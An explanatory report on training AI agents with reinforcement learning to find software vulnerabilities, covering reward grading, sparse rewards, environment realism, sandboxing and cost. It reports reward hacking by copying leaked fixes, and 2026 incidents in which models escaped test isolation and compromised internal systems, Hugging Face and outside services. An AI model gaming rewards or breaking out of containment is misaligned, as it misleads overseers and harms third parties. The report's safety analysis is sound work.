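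Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* after training a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. The two results are compatible if short training mainly sharpens existing skills and long, varied training sometimes adds new ones. Neither study involved searching for vulnerabilities.

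Most of the evidence from the security studies suggests that RL mainly improves reliability. Vijay and colleagues ran each Antares model three times and found that RL reduced the variation in score between runs by 42% to 65%. They consider this the main effect of RL. After RL, VulAgentRL made 4.3 lookups per function instead of 7.6, and its answers improved. It had learned to make the lookups from worked examples, and RL trained it to choose among them.

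In work by Lbath and colleagues, an AI agent directly changed 0.0002% of Gemma-4-31B's weights so that the model would start editing code when it got stuck reading. This raised its success rate from 45.5% to 59.8%, slightly more than 384 attempts of RL had done. Such a small change could hardly have taught the model to repair software, so the model must already have had the ability to make these repairs and had been failing to use it. The same edit would do little for a model without that ability, and a comparable edit to the smaller Gemma raised its success rate by only 7 points.

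Some results suggest that RL changes how a model works. Before RL, all three Antares models used a similar mix of commands, about 30% of them searches. Afterwards, searches made up nearly 90% of the two smaller models' commands, while the largest kept a more even balance between searching and reading. No one had shown the models these strategies, but each model built its own from commands it already used. The smallest improved partly by naming more files per task, 4.2 instead of 1.3, which caught more of the flawed files but made each guess slightly less likely to be right.

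Whether this counts as a new skill may matter less in practice than it seems. If RL raises a model's chance of finding a certain flaw from one in a thousand per run to one in fifty, then fifty runs are about as likely to succeed as a thousand were before, and the search costs a twentieth as much. It would become affordable to find many flaws that the model could already have found, but only at too great an expense.

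Greater reliability may also make discovery harder. If RL makes a model's attempts more alike, a thousand runs may follow the same few ideas and miss flaws that a more erratic model would have found. Untried approaches matter more when searching for unknown flaws than when fixing a bug, where one working approach is enough. Du and colleagues saw repeated attempts get stuck on the same ideas even without RL. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 tried minor variations of the same idea eight times and failed every time.

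The opposite risk is that a model learns to always report a flaw. Every test task in the Antares study contained one, so a model that reported nothing was always wrong. The reward also discouraged giving up too early. After RL, all three models were less likely to report nothing, which is an improvement on those tasks. In a real search, where most files have no serious flaw, the same tendency would produce false alarms.

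### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how much RL on security tasks improves a model's ability to discover unknown flaws. To test this, researchers could train two copies of one capable model, one with RL on security tasks and the other with an equal amount of RL on ordinary programming. Both copies and the original would then search the same versions of the same programs, with the same scaffold and budget and without refusing any of the work. Researchers would count the confirmed, previously unknown flaws that each model found.

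If the two trained copies did equally well and both beat the original, Anthropic's explanation would look right, and RL would matter mainly as part of general training. If the copy with security training found many more flaws, practice on security tasks would be worth paying for. Recording how results changed with the number of runs would also help. If an advantage disappeared after a thousand runs, that would suggest the training had made the model more reliable. If it persisted, that would suggest the model had gained a new skill, at least within realistic budgets.

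Like any fair test of discovery, the comparison would be expensive, because researchers would have to repeat each search many times and find enough experts to confirm the findings without knowing which copy had produced them. OpenAI is in a good position to run a simpler version. It has Astra, GPT-6 Cyber (the security model built from Astra), and a scaffold that has already searched the Linux kernel with two different models. Running both models through the same search, with the same budget and kernel version, would show what the security training as a whole had added. To show how much of that came from RL, OpenAI would also have to test a version trained without it.

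## How can an agent be rewarded for finding what nobody knew was there?

The training studies that describe their tasks all used known flaws. Researchers had little choice, because a known flaw gives the grader an answer to check against. For example, if a developer knows that a badge printer fails on names longer than 20 characters, a short program can score any attempt to make it fail that way. The developer has no answer to put in the grader when nobody knows whether the printer has a flaw.

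### The missing answer

People can investigate the flaws an agent reports in real software, but they can't tell whether it missed any. Partly for this reason, *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) rates AI systems by the share of their results that prove correct. A reward based on that share could train a model to make fewer false reports, but it couldn't penalise the model for overlooking a flaw or give it credit for rightly concluding that a program is sound.

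Vulnerability reports take a long time to check. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that the speed of verifying, disclosing and patching them now limited progress. Training needs much faster verdicts. If one expert spent an hour checking each security attempt in Xiaomi's run, the roughly 1,000 attempts in each step would take about six months.

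A flaw also stops being unknown once somebody finds it. Suppose six out of 64 attempts find the same unknown flaw in the badge printer. Training makes the steps in those six attempts more likely, so the model gets better at finding a flaw that its developers now know about. It gets better at finding other unknown flaws only if those steps also work elsewhere.

Unknown flaws have no recorded answer to score an agent against, so published work trains on known ones. The developers hide the answer from the model, use it to score each attempt, and hope the skill carries over to unknown flaws. *MiMo-V2.6* takes its answers from old crash records. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which trains models to judge whether code is flawed, takes them from public vulnerability databases. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a small model practises gaining full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary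 account, and the grader checks whether it succeeds.

### What a wrong verdict does to training

Grading isn't easy even when the intended flaw is known. A large C or C++ program can have dozens of reachable crashes, according to *MiMo-V2.6*, so the grader has to tell the intended flaw from the others. CyberGym's before-and-after rule can get this wrong. If the patch was incomplete, the rule rejects a correct input because the patched version still crashes. An unrelated change between the two versions can also flip the verdict. Xiaomi also ruled out a language model as the judge because its verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

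A wrong verdict in a test only makes the score slightly inaccurate, but in training it changes the model. Wrongly rejecting an attempt makes good steps less likely, and wrongly accepting one makes bad steps more likely. If the grader is inconsistent, two identical attempts can push the model in opposite directions.

Wrongly accepting failures does the most damage when real successes are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of the failures. Then 1,000 attempts would produce 20 real successes and about 20 false ones. About half of the rewarded attempts would be failures, even though the grader was right 98% of the time.

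Errors in practice can be much larger than that. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, then compared several graders with their own manual review. A grader that accepted any crash credited Kimi K2.5 with seven flaws in Chrome's engine when the model had reproduced only two. The before-and-after rule instead rejected 204 of 464 genuine successes. Used as a reward, it would have denied the strongest agent, running GPT-5.5, credit for 56 of its 106 successes on Linux.

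Lee and colleagues had better results with a judging model that compares how the flawed, fixed and latest versions of the program respond. About 99% of the successes it credited were genuine, and it missed only about 3% of the genuine ones. This result is compatible with Xiaomi's objection to judging models, because Lee and colleagues were testing finished models and could correct the judge's few mistakes by hand. In a training run, the model being trained is rewarded for anything the judge accepts, so a type of mistake that is rare in a test could become common.

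A judging model has less evidence when it must assess an argument instead of a crash. In an example from *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a model correctly reported a use-after-free, but its explanation misidentified the step that released the memory. An outdated comment in the code misled the judging model too, so it missed the error. *VULPO* (2025), which uses a judging model for its rewards, calls the judge's reliability critical.

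Rewarding only the final verdict avoids the need for a judge, but it encourages guessing. When Li and colleagues trained their model this way, it called both the flawed and the repaired version of a function flawed in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under their fuller reward. But the fuller reward relied on a stronger model that had received a hint about each flaw, and no such hint is available when searching for unknown flaws.

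### Checking for harm

Some graders can recognize a previously unknown flaw by detecting the harm it causes. A sanitizer, for example, reports a memory error whether or not anyone knew about it. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar checker for cross-site scripting, a web flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The checker has no information about where a flaw might be. It replays the agent's attack on a clean copy of the website, with only the access a real attacker would have, and detects whether the code runs in the victim's browser.

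The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 with this checker on the latest releases of 50 web applications, spending up to $20 on each. It reported 30 flaws, all genuine, and 24 were previously unknown. When the same agent had to judge its own work, it reported 27 flaws, of which only 10 were genuine.

A simpler version of the checker, which only looked for code running in the browser, accepted 111 reports on 27 of the applications, but only 10 were genuine. In many of the others, the agent had changed the website's data directly, which an outside attacker couldn't do. The full checker accepted 14 reports on the same applications, all of them genuine. Opus 4.6 wasn't being trained in this experiment, but if it had been, about 90% of the rewards from the simpler checker would have gone to false reports.

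Lyu and colleagues used their checker to filter an agent's reports, so their study doesn't show whether training an agent on the checker's results would make the agent better at finding flaws. The checker also can't determine whether a flaw is new. Six of the 30 flaws were already known but not yet fixed.

Running an input on the latest version of a program gives a partial test of novelty, because a crash there can't come from a flaw that the developers have successfully fixed. Lee and colleagues noticed two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine this way while their agents were working on known ones. Google paid a $20,000 reward for one. A third find, in Firefox's engine, was a duplicate. Xiaomi's grader would not have rewarded an agent for any of these, because the crash was not the one in its records. Training agents to reproduce known flaws can therefore discourage accidental discoveries.

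### Which flaws a machine can check

Automatic checking works best when the harm looks the same in every program. The more a flaw depends on a program's purpose, the more someone has to specify beforehand.

| Kind of flaw | What a check can observe | What somebody must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | The program touches memory it shouldn't | Nothing about the program's purpose |
| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's code runs in a victim's browser | Who counts as attacker and victim |
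| Gaining full control of a machine | An ordinary account acquires full powers | The account the attacker starts with |
| Permission or business-logic error | Somebody does something the application's rules forbid | The rules themselves |

Lyu and colleagues think their approach would also work for other web flaws with a visible effect, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Each kind of flaw would need its own checker.

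Permission errors are harder. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Graylog, a program for managing activity logs. An ordinary user could create an access token, which works like a password, for an administrator's account. Graylog responded exactly as it did when users created tokens for themselves, so no crash or error message revealed the problem. To test agents on 132 flaws of this general kind, the researchers had to define the forbidden result for each one from the published report and the developers' fix, so this method works only for flaws that somebody already understands.

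The best agent in that test, running Claude Opus 4.8, found the target flaw in 23% of its attempts. In one application, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but missed the target, so it scored zero. The score is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws of any kind an agent can find.

Logic flaws are easier to check once someone has written down the rules precisely. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates the workings of smart-home devices into formal logic, and a program then looks for ways to break the rules. The system found 35 logic flaws in 27 devices, 30 of them previously unknown. For software without written rules, a language model could guess them, but a wrong guess would make the grader wrong too.

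Developers can train agents only on tasks they can grade, which probably skews what the agents learn to find. *MiMo-V2.6* gives the size of the OSS-Fuzz collection as one reason for choosing reproduction, since no other security task has nearly as many confirmed cases. A model trained on these cases gets plenty of practice with memory errors but none with flaws such as a website showing one customer another customer's invoices. The skew would also be easy to miss, because tests and large searches favour memory errors too.

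The lack of this practice could matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues examined 1,353 failed attempts and found that the most common problem, in 35% of them, was a failure to identify who should be allowed to do what. A model can cause crashes without having to identify this.

### When almost every attempt fails

Even a perfect grader is little use if the model almost never succeeds, a problem that researchers call sparse reward. Xiaomi and Li and colleagues both used a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, the method gives each attempt a value called its advantage:

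advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group

If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.9375 and each failure has −0.0625, so training makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely. If all 16 fail, the average and every advantage are zero, so the model learns nothing from that group, even if one attempt came very close.

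If a model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that every attempt in a group of *n* fails is 0.98^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^*n*. The table shows the chance of at least one success for this model and for one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

| Attempts in the group | At a 2% success rate | At a 0.1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 2% |
| 64 | 73% | 6% |
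| 128 | 92% | 12% |

Xiaomi used groups of 16 attempts, so on a task with a 2% success rate, all 16 would fail about 72% of the time and the model would learn nothing from them. *MiMo-V2.6* describes filtering out groups in which every attempt fails or every one passes, but the developer still has to pay for those attempts.

These figures explain why several developers told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts will usually include a success. A flaw like the one Anthropic found in OpenBSD, which took about a thousand runs, may be closer to the right-hand column, where even 128 attempts would usually include no success.

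Spreading attempts across more tasks is sometimes better than making a bigger group of attempts at each one. A developer who can run 128 attempts could make them all at one task with a 2% success rate, and would have a 92% chance of learning something from it. With 16 attempts at each of eight such tasks, the developer would learn something from about two of them on average. The second plan is better, but it requires a large supply of tasks that are hard but not too hard. Collections of known flaws can provide these tasks, but nobody can measure beforehand how hard an unknown flaw will be to find.

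A success rate of zero is particularly hard to interpret. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with that result might be impossible unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. No one has done that for a program with no known flaw, so after 128 failures the developer can't tell whether the program has a well-hidden flaw or none.

Developers can make rewards less sparse by giving credit for partial progress, as Du and colleagues did with a series of milestones. *VULPO* reports that training became somewhat more stable when the model also earned credit for pointing to the right part of the code. Both approaches depend on knowing where the flaw is, so neither can be used in a search for unknown flaws.

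Another approach is to start with easier tasks. One person told Barber and Denain that a good mixture might include tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks the model never solves at first become learnable as it improves. Similarly, practice on known flaws could make a model good enough to occasionally find unknown ones, and so to learn from rewards for discovery, but only if the skill carries over.

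### Does practice on known flaws carry over?

The best reason to expect that training on known flaws will help an agent find unknown ones is that a flaw looks the same in the code before and after somebody reports it. A model that learns to recognise errors such as missing length checks from the code alone should be able to recognise them in code that nobody has examined.

However, known flaws are a biased sample. People and fuzzers managed to find them but missed the flaws that remain in well-tested software.

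There is good evidence that training carries over to new examples of a familiar kind of flaw. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, the small model's success rate rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after it imitated worked examples, and to 93.3% after RL. None of the specific test cases appeared in training, so the model did more than memorise answers. But ten of the 12 test scenarios belonged to families of flaws it had practised on, and the other two are too few to show whether it could handle a new family.

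Recognizing familiar patterns may be enough to find many unknown vulnerabilities. Many of the zero-days that agents found in 2026 were unnoticed instances of well-known kinds of error, such as use-after-free. So the objection that training teaches only familiar patterns is weaker for memory errors than for flaws that depend on one application's rules.

The evidence that training carries over to new projects is weaker than it first appears. Li and colleagues tested their model on 217 projects it had not trained on, and RL raised the share of flawed functions it caught from 42% to 58%. They argue that the model became better at identifying flaws, not just readier to report them. But their figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 44% of the safe functions, up from about 32%, so much of the change does seem to be a greater readiness to report flaws. The model still improved somewhat,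 since it correctly judged both the flawed and the safe version of a function in 30.2% of pairs, up from 24.8% before RL.

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for the objection. They removed names, version numbers and other identifying details from applications with known flaws, so that agents couldn't recognise the software. They then restored the software's identity for 20 of the flaws, without revealing the flaws. The share of successful attempts rose from 21% to 41%. In about a quarter of the attempts with the names restored, the agent referred to earlier vulnerabilities or to flaws it expected in that product.

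Some of the benefit came from knowing how the software works, which human experts use too, so the result doesn't mean half of the successes were memorised. Recognising an application could also mislead an agent. Kimi K2.6 recognised the code-hosting program Gitea and pursued old vulnerabilities unrelated to the target. The experiment shows how much agents rely on familiar software, but not whether RL makes them rely on it more, because it didn't compare models before and after RL.

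Tests on flaws reported after a model's training ended can rule out some of this. Lyu and colleagues ran such a test on 45 versions of web applications with known cross-site scripting flaws, all published after Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025. The agent found the listed flaw in 36% of the versions and a different real flaw in another 13%.

Recent flaws can still follow old patterns, so a good score on them wouldn't settle the argument about transfer. For a stronger test, researchers could leave whole families of flaws out of the security training and compare the model's results on those families before and after. They would need the earlier results because general training data will contain examples of most families. If the model improved only on the families it had practised, developers would need a separate supply of gradable tasks for each kind of flaw they wanted it to find.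 If it also improved on the others, and found more confirmed zero-days among them, the case for training on known flaws would be much stronger.

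## What makes a training environment authentic, and how is it kept sealed?

Practice on gradable tasks helps little if the tasks look nothing like the software an agent will later search. The badge printer would make poor practice because somebody invented the program, put the flaw in deliberately and left almost no other code to read. A developer can improve on each of these points separately, so most environments are authentic in some ways and artificial in others. Real software runs more slowly than a simulation, but an agent that practises on it learns skills that also work outside training.

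### What can be real and what can be artificial

A training environment can use real software or programs its designers invented. Many people change a real program over the years, so it collects outdated comments, half-finished features and several ways of doing the same thing. An invented program usually contains only what the task needs. A tool could do well on DECREE, the stripped-down operating system in DARPA's 2016 contest, without encountering most of what makes Linux hard to analyse.

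A training environment can use real software but feed it input in an artificial way. *MiMo-V2.6* describes Xiaomi's security tasks, in which the model gets a project's source code from the time of the original bug report. The model tests the code through a fuzzing harness, so it doesn't have to work out how an attacker's data would reach the part under test, and some flaws it triggers this way may be unreachable in the finished product.

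Flaws can be natural or planted. The natural flaw in FFmpeg, for example, began as an old mistake that became dangerous when the code was later reorganised. Someone planting a flaw would be unlikely to think of that, and would probably choose an error that is easy to describe and check. Planted flaws have the advantage of being new, so a model can't have read about them, whereas a natural flaw with a confirmed answer is usually public.

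An authentic environment also lets the agent work as a researcher would. CyberGym gives agents the source code but withholds the compiled program, so they can only reason about what an input would do. Xiaomi supplies both because human researchers run the target in a debugger, look at its memory and adjust their input. Being able to run the program probably matters a lot, given that feedback nearly doubled the pass rate in SWE-Test.

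Xiaomi built a range of very simple scaffolds for training its model rather than using the scaffold that customers will use, although training in that one might also seem authentic. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that commercial scaffolds add long instructions and many extra steps, and a reward for completing the task can't show which of them helped. Xiaomi varied the simple scaffolds during training so that the model wouldn't depend on how any one of them works.

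The size and clutter of the code matter because much of discovery is deciding what to ignore. A model that trains on short excerpts practises the easier part of the job, as Semgrep's test on the OpenBSD flaw suggests. Xiaomi's model gets the whole project, but it is also told which function must crash, which removes most of the search.

Finally, real targets have defences. Some are part of the software, such as the sandbox around a browser. If an environment leaves these out, a model can learn exploits that fail elsewhere, as most of OpenAI's kernel exploits did in Google's hardened set-up. Other defences are people or programs that watch for attacks and respond. An agent practising break-ins needs to face such a defender, because a clumsy attacker sets off alarms on a real network. Nobody is watching for an agent that searches for vulnerabilities in open-source code on its own machine, so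 an environment for practising discovery can be authentic without a defender.

### Microsoft's abstract network

In 2021 Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, a simulated company network for RL research. The agent starts with control of one machine and tries to spread to others. It can attack the machine it is on, attack another machine, or use stolen login details to connect to one. It earns a reward for each machine it takes over, and the reward is larger for a database server than for a test machine. The agent can't see the whole network at the start, so it has to explore.

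The simulator doesn't carry out real attacks. It represents each vulnerability as a short entry that lists the conditions for using it, the chance that an attack succeeds, and what the attacker gains. When an agent uses a vulnerability, the simulator checks the conditions and picks the outcome at random, based on the listed chance of success. The defender is equally simple, and it notices infected machines with a fixed probability and wipes them.

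In one example, an ideal attacker could take over a network in about 20 actions. People needed about 50 on their first try, and an agent acting at random needed about 500. Microsoft tried several RL methods on a simple network, and some reached human level within 50 rounds of practice. One agent trained on a network of size 4 also did well on one of size 10, so it had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves.

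However, the agent could not have discovered a vulnerability, because it chose from attacks the designers had written down. It could learn which to try first, but it had no code to read and no way to find an attack that was not on the list.

Microsoft called the simulation "simplistic" and listed the lack of realistic network traffic among its limitations. But it also saw advantages in the simplicity, which let researchers run experiments quickly and prevented anyone from using a trained agent directly against a real network. Environments built on real projects lack that safeguard, because a model that learns to crash a real video library in a container can crash the same version of that library anywhere.

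Researchers were still choosing simulations for their speed in 2025. In *Reinforcement Learning for Automated Cybersecurity Penetration Testing*, López-Montero, Álvarez-Aldana and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to choose which existing tools to run against a website. They used simulated websites for training because they found that real environments ran slowly and few copies could run at once. They also wanted more variety than the available practice sites offered, and they didn't want an agent in training to knock a real network offline. They used real web applications only for the final test, and these were practice applications deliberately built with many flaws.

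By 2026 a company with thousands of processors could train on real software at scale, but real software made the training much more complicated. Each attempt in Xiaomi's run averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, and each training step included about 25,000 attempts. Some attempts took far longer than others, so once Xiaomi had enough for a step, it interrupted the unfinished ones and resumed them in the next step. Real programs can also behave differently from one run to the next, which would make the reward partly random. *MiMo-V2.6* describes rerunning the checks on programming tasks eight times to screen out tasks with unstable results.

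For tasks that resemble office work, Xiaomi collected real documents but had AI agents write imitations of the business software. The imitations reproduce the software's normal operations and error messages, run locally, and return to the same starting point after every attempt. This works because the software is only a means of completing the task. It wouldn't work for vulnerability discovery, because a program that imitates another's normal behaviour is unlikely to have the same hidden flaws.

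### Who supplies environments

Academic groups have tried generating environments automatically. *unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) hides short secret tokens in a real Linux system running in a container for the agent to find. Each hiding place relies on one feature of the operating system, such as the extra labels that Linux can attach to a file without changing its contents.

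Bradway and colleagues used language models to invent places to hide a token, but kept the rest of the container the same each time. A model wrote one script to hide the token and another to recover it. Automatic checks then tested whether the token stayed hidden from a plain search of the disk and whether the recovery script worked in a fresh folder. Of 750 attempts, 656 (87%) passed. The researchers also reproduced an earlier method, Endless Terminals, in which a model writes the entire container. Only about 17% of those attempts passed. Most of the others failed because the container didn't build or the task's own tests failed.

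A generator can make each container resemble a web server, mail server or similar machine, with suitable users, settings and invented logs. It also hides eight tokens in each container to make rewards less sparse. At the start of training, the small Qwen3-8B model could find about 11.6% of the tokens in a set of test exercises. If its chances of finding each of the eight tokens were independent, it would find at least one, and so earn some reward, in about 63% of attempts.

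RL raised the model's success rate on those exercises to 43.6%. After training, the model also solved 32 of 100 hacking exercises from a separate collection. Training changed which of these it could solve, with the largest gain in forensics. These results show that a model can learn practical Linux skills from automatically generated tasks. A vulnerability researcher needs those skills, but the model gets no practice at recognising vulnerabilities because nothing in a unix-ctf container is flawed.

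Bradway and colleagues also describe other sources of training material. CTF-Dojo packages 658 existing exercises from the security teaching site pwn.college. Endless Terminals contains 3,255 generated tasks, and Nemotron-Terminal has roughly 366,000 records of agents working at a command line. These large numbers can be misleading, because in most of the collections the researchers compared, no more than about 30% of the tasks needed real knowledge of the operating system. That figure is approximate because an AI model classified the tasks, but many "terminal" tasks seem to be ordinary programming exercises.

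In May 2026, Bugcrowd began selling environments that are closer to vulnerability research. They use technology from Mayhem Security, whose system won DARPA's 2016 contest. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company offers "hundreds of thousands" of them, all built from open-source software. Agents must find bugs, trigger them, judge whether an attacker could exploit them and write fixes, and they receive a score at each stage. Bugcrowd says that language model developers already use the product and that it replaces years of engineering with a few weeks' work.

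These are a vendor's claims, and the number is hard to interpret. OSS-Fuzz had found about 50,000 bugs in more than eight years, so Bugcrowd may be counting several tasks for each flaw, or several versions of the same program. It may also have found many bugs with its own tools, as Mayhem did in Debian. The number of distinct flaws and projects would be more informative. For example, the 656 working scripts in unix-ctf used only 155 distinct techniques.

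Bugcrowd released ExploitBench at about the same time, so one company now offers both training for security models and a test of them. A good score would mean less if a model had trained on tasks from the test's designers, though offering both doesn't make the test unfair.

| Environment | Software | Flaws | Defender who reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBattleSim (Microsoft) | Invented network that runs no real code | Planted | Yes, a very simple one |
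| unix-ctf (Bradway and colleagues) | Real Linux with invented contents | None, only hidden tokens | None described |
| Xiaomi's security tasks (*MiMo-V2.6*) | Real open-source projects | Natural and already known | None described |
| Bugcrowd's environments (SiliconANGLE) | Real open-source projects, by the company's account | Real, by the company's account | None described |

None of the published descriptions combines real software with a defender who reacts, though this would matter mainly for practising break-ins. A more serious limitation for discovery is that the tasks are designed so that the agent can succeed. Unix-ctf always has a token to find, and Xiaomi's tasks always have a crash, whereas a real search may have nothing to find. These environments also lack maintainers who can decide that a reported flaw is intended behaviour. They rely on open-source code, so agents get no practice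 with commercial products and online services whose code is secret.

### When the answer leaks in

Using real flaws creates a further problem, because the developers have usually published the fix. If an agent can find that fix, it can earn the reward without solving the task. Xiaomi calls this form of reward hacking "solution leakage".

*MiMo-V2.6* describes several examples from tasks in which the model had to repair an old version of a program. Sometimes the model obtained a newer release of the program and copied the repair from it. In other attempts it read the developers' discussion of the bug or the record of their fix. The repaired program then passed its tests, so a grader that relied only on the tests would have given full reward.

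If a model can look up an existing fix during training, it can earn reward without investigating the code. Checking for an existing fix is often sensible in a programmer's job, but the habit would be useless in a search for unknown vulnerabilities, where nobody has published an answer. The resulting scores would also overstate how well the model investigates code.

Cutting off internet access removes only some of the leaks. Developers often prepare a practice task by applying the real fix and checking that the tests pass, which can leave traces of the fix in stored files. The project's saved history may also run past the date of the bug. Xiaomi removed these traces but kept the earlier history, which a real programmer would have, and the outside packages needed to build the program offline. Similarly, unix-ctf deletes the script that hides each token after the script has run.

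Xiaomi then had another AI agent look for ways to cheat in the finished environments. The agent found many that the company hadn't seen during training. Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and testing, finding more cheats along the way, until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. This is a good test, but a model that becomes more capable during training might still find a cheat that the agent missed. So the company kept checking records of the model's attempts throughout the run and gave no reward for attempts where it confirmed cheating.

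*MiMo-V2.6* describes this cleaning for programming tasks, but security tasks based on old flaws have the same weakness. A published fix usually shows where the flaw is, even if the agent still has to write an input that triggers it. Leaks may be harder to notice in a security task because a good security agent searches for exposed information as part of its work.

### The 2026 escapes

Isolation also protects everyone outside the environment. Connecting an agent to a real network would make training more realistic, since the agent could look up documentation and deal with working services, but it would also be less safe. Security agents are especially hard to isolate because the container around an agent is software too, and an agent that is good at finding flaws may find one there.

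In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that should have isolated them during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised parts of the company's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. The more capable Astra was already under development but was not involved, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

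METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. If so, the escape began much as solution leakage does, with agents looking outside the environment for information that would help their score.

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had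 done.

In these incidents, OpenAI's models got around existing controls, whereas Anthropic's tests lacked a barrier that the testers believed they had. Stronger containers might have helped in the first case but not in the second, where someone needed to check that the container was closed.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in RL on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned RL run was still on hold when OpenAI published this account on August 18.

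The new rules required stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code. OpenAI also arranged its networks so that breaking into one part shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. It applied the strictest level to Astra and all security-related work, and said meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

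Despite these measures, another lapse occurred on September 20, when one of OpenAI's advanced models exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet and the company paused training work for the rest of the month, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the…* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any company continues a major RL run.

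Both companies then restricted their models' access to the live internet. On October 9 Anthropic suspended it for all internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without internet access, using stored copies and simulations of the web instead. By November it could also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it had added an automatic stop for any training job in which monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Those details come from the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

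Former employees of the leading companies had doubted that such isolation was practical. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said keeping data centres separate from the internet would require research teams to work inside them. He called this "a lot of overhead" and wasn't sure the safety benefits would justify the burden on a company that did it alone. OpenAI's policy doesn't settle that argument, because a company can cut off the models it is training without disconnecting the whole data centre. Staff can still work remotely, but a model could get out through their connections if the software meant to contain it failed.

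Lack of live internet access probably hinders vulnerability discovery less than many other skills. Anthropic disconnected the containers in which Mythos Preview searched for zero-days, and the model still found thousands. An agent can read, build and run open-source software offline if it has the other packages the software needs. Researchers can also run local copies of many web applications, as Lyu and colleagues did in their work on cross-site scripting.

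Training copies lose more realism when the original is an online service that only its owner can run. A stored web page can't respond to an unexpected request as the real service would, and a simulated service contains only the flaws its designers added, deliberately or by accident. An agent could still learn general skills from these copies, but it would get little practice with the permission errors and business rules that make real services difficult. A stored copy of the web can also leak solutions, because it may include the published fix.

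### Why an escape matters more in training

Most of these incidents happened during evaluations, which don't change the models' weights. An escape during an evaluation can harm outsiders, but it doesn't make the model more likely to escape again. In training, if an agent escaped and found something that raised its score, the algorithm would make the steps that led there more likely. Shao (2026), in *AI agents are going rogue*, reports that researchers already blame the year's incidents on the companies' training methods and the rush to release models.

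Training also involves far more attempts than most evaluations. At 25,000 attempts per step, a run like Xiaomi's reaches a million after 40 steps. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of an isolation failure, the chance of at least one failure by then would be about 63%. The real rate is unknown and would change as the model improved, but a failure too rare to appear in a few thousand test runs could still happen during training.

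Anthropic's incidents suggest another difficulty, which is that agents find it harder to tell an exercise from a real network as training environments become more authentic. An agent that practises on thousands of convincing copies may learn that a realistic target is usually part of an exercise. If a misconfiguration then connects it to a real network, it could mistake the warning signs for realistic details of the simulation. Crude simulations would make the difference easier to see, but they would give the agent much poorer practice at finding real flaws.

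## What would the engineering and compute cost?

To train a model on realistic software, a developer has to build or buy the tasks, then pay for compute (time on specialised processors) while the model attempts each task many times. Public figures for these costs range from cents to millions of dollars, mainly because they cover different things. Few concern security, and none comes from training a model to find unknown vulnerabilities.

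### Building the tasks

Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain in early 2026 put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex programming task could cost $20,000, but that was rare. The environment can be a separate expense. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts a working copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a more complex product, such as Slack, can cost around $300,000. One copy may support hundreds of tasks, and developers reuse it for later models, so its cost per task is much lower. Developers pay four to five times as much for tasks that rivals can't also buy.

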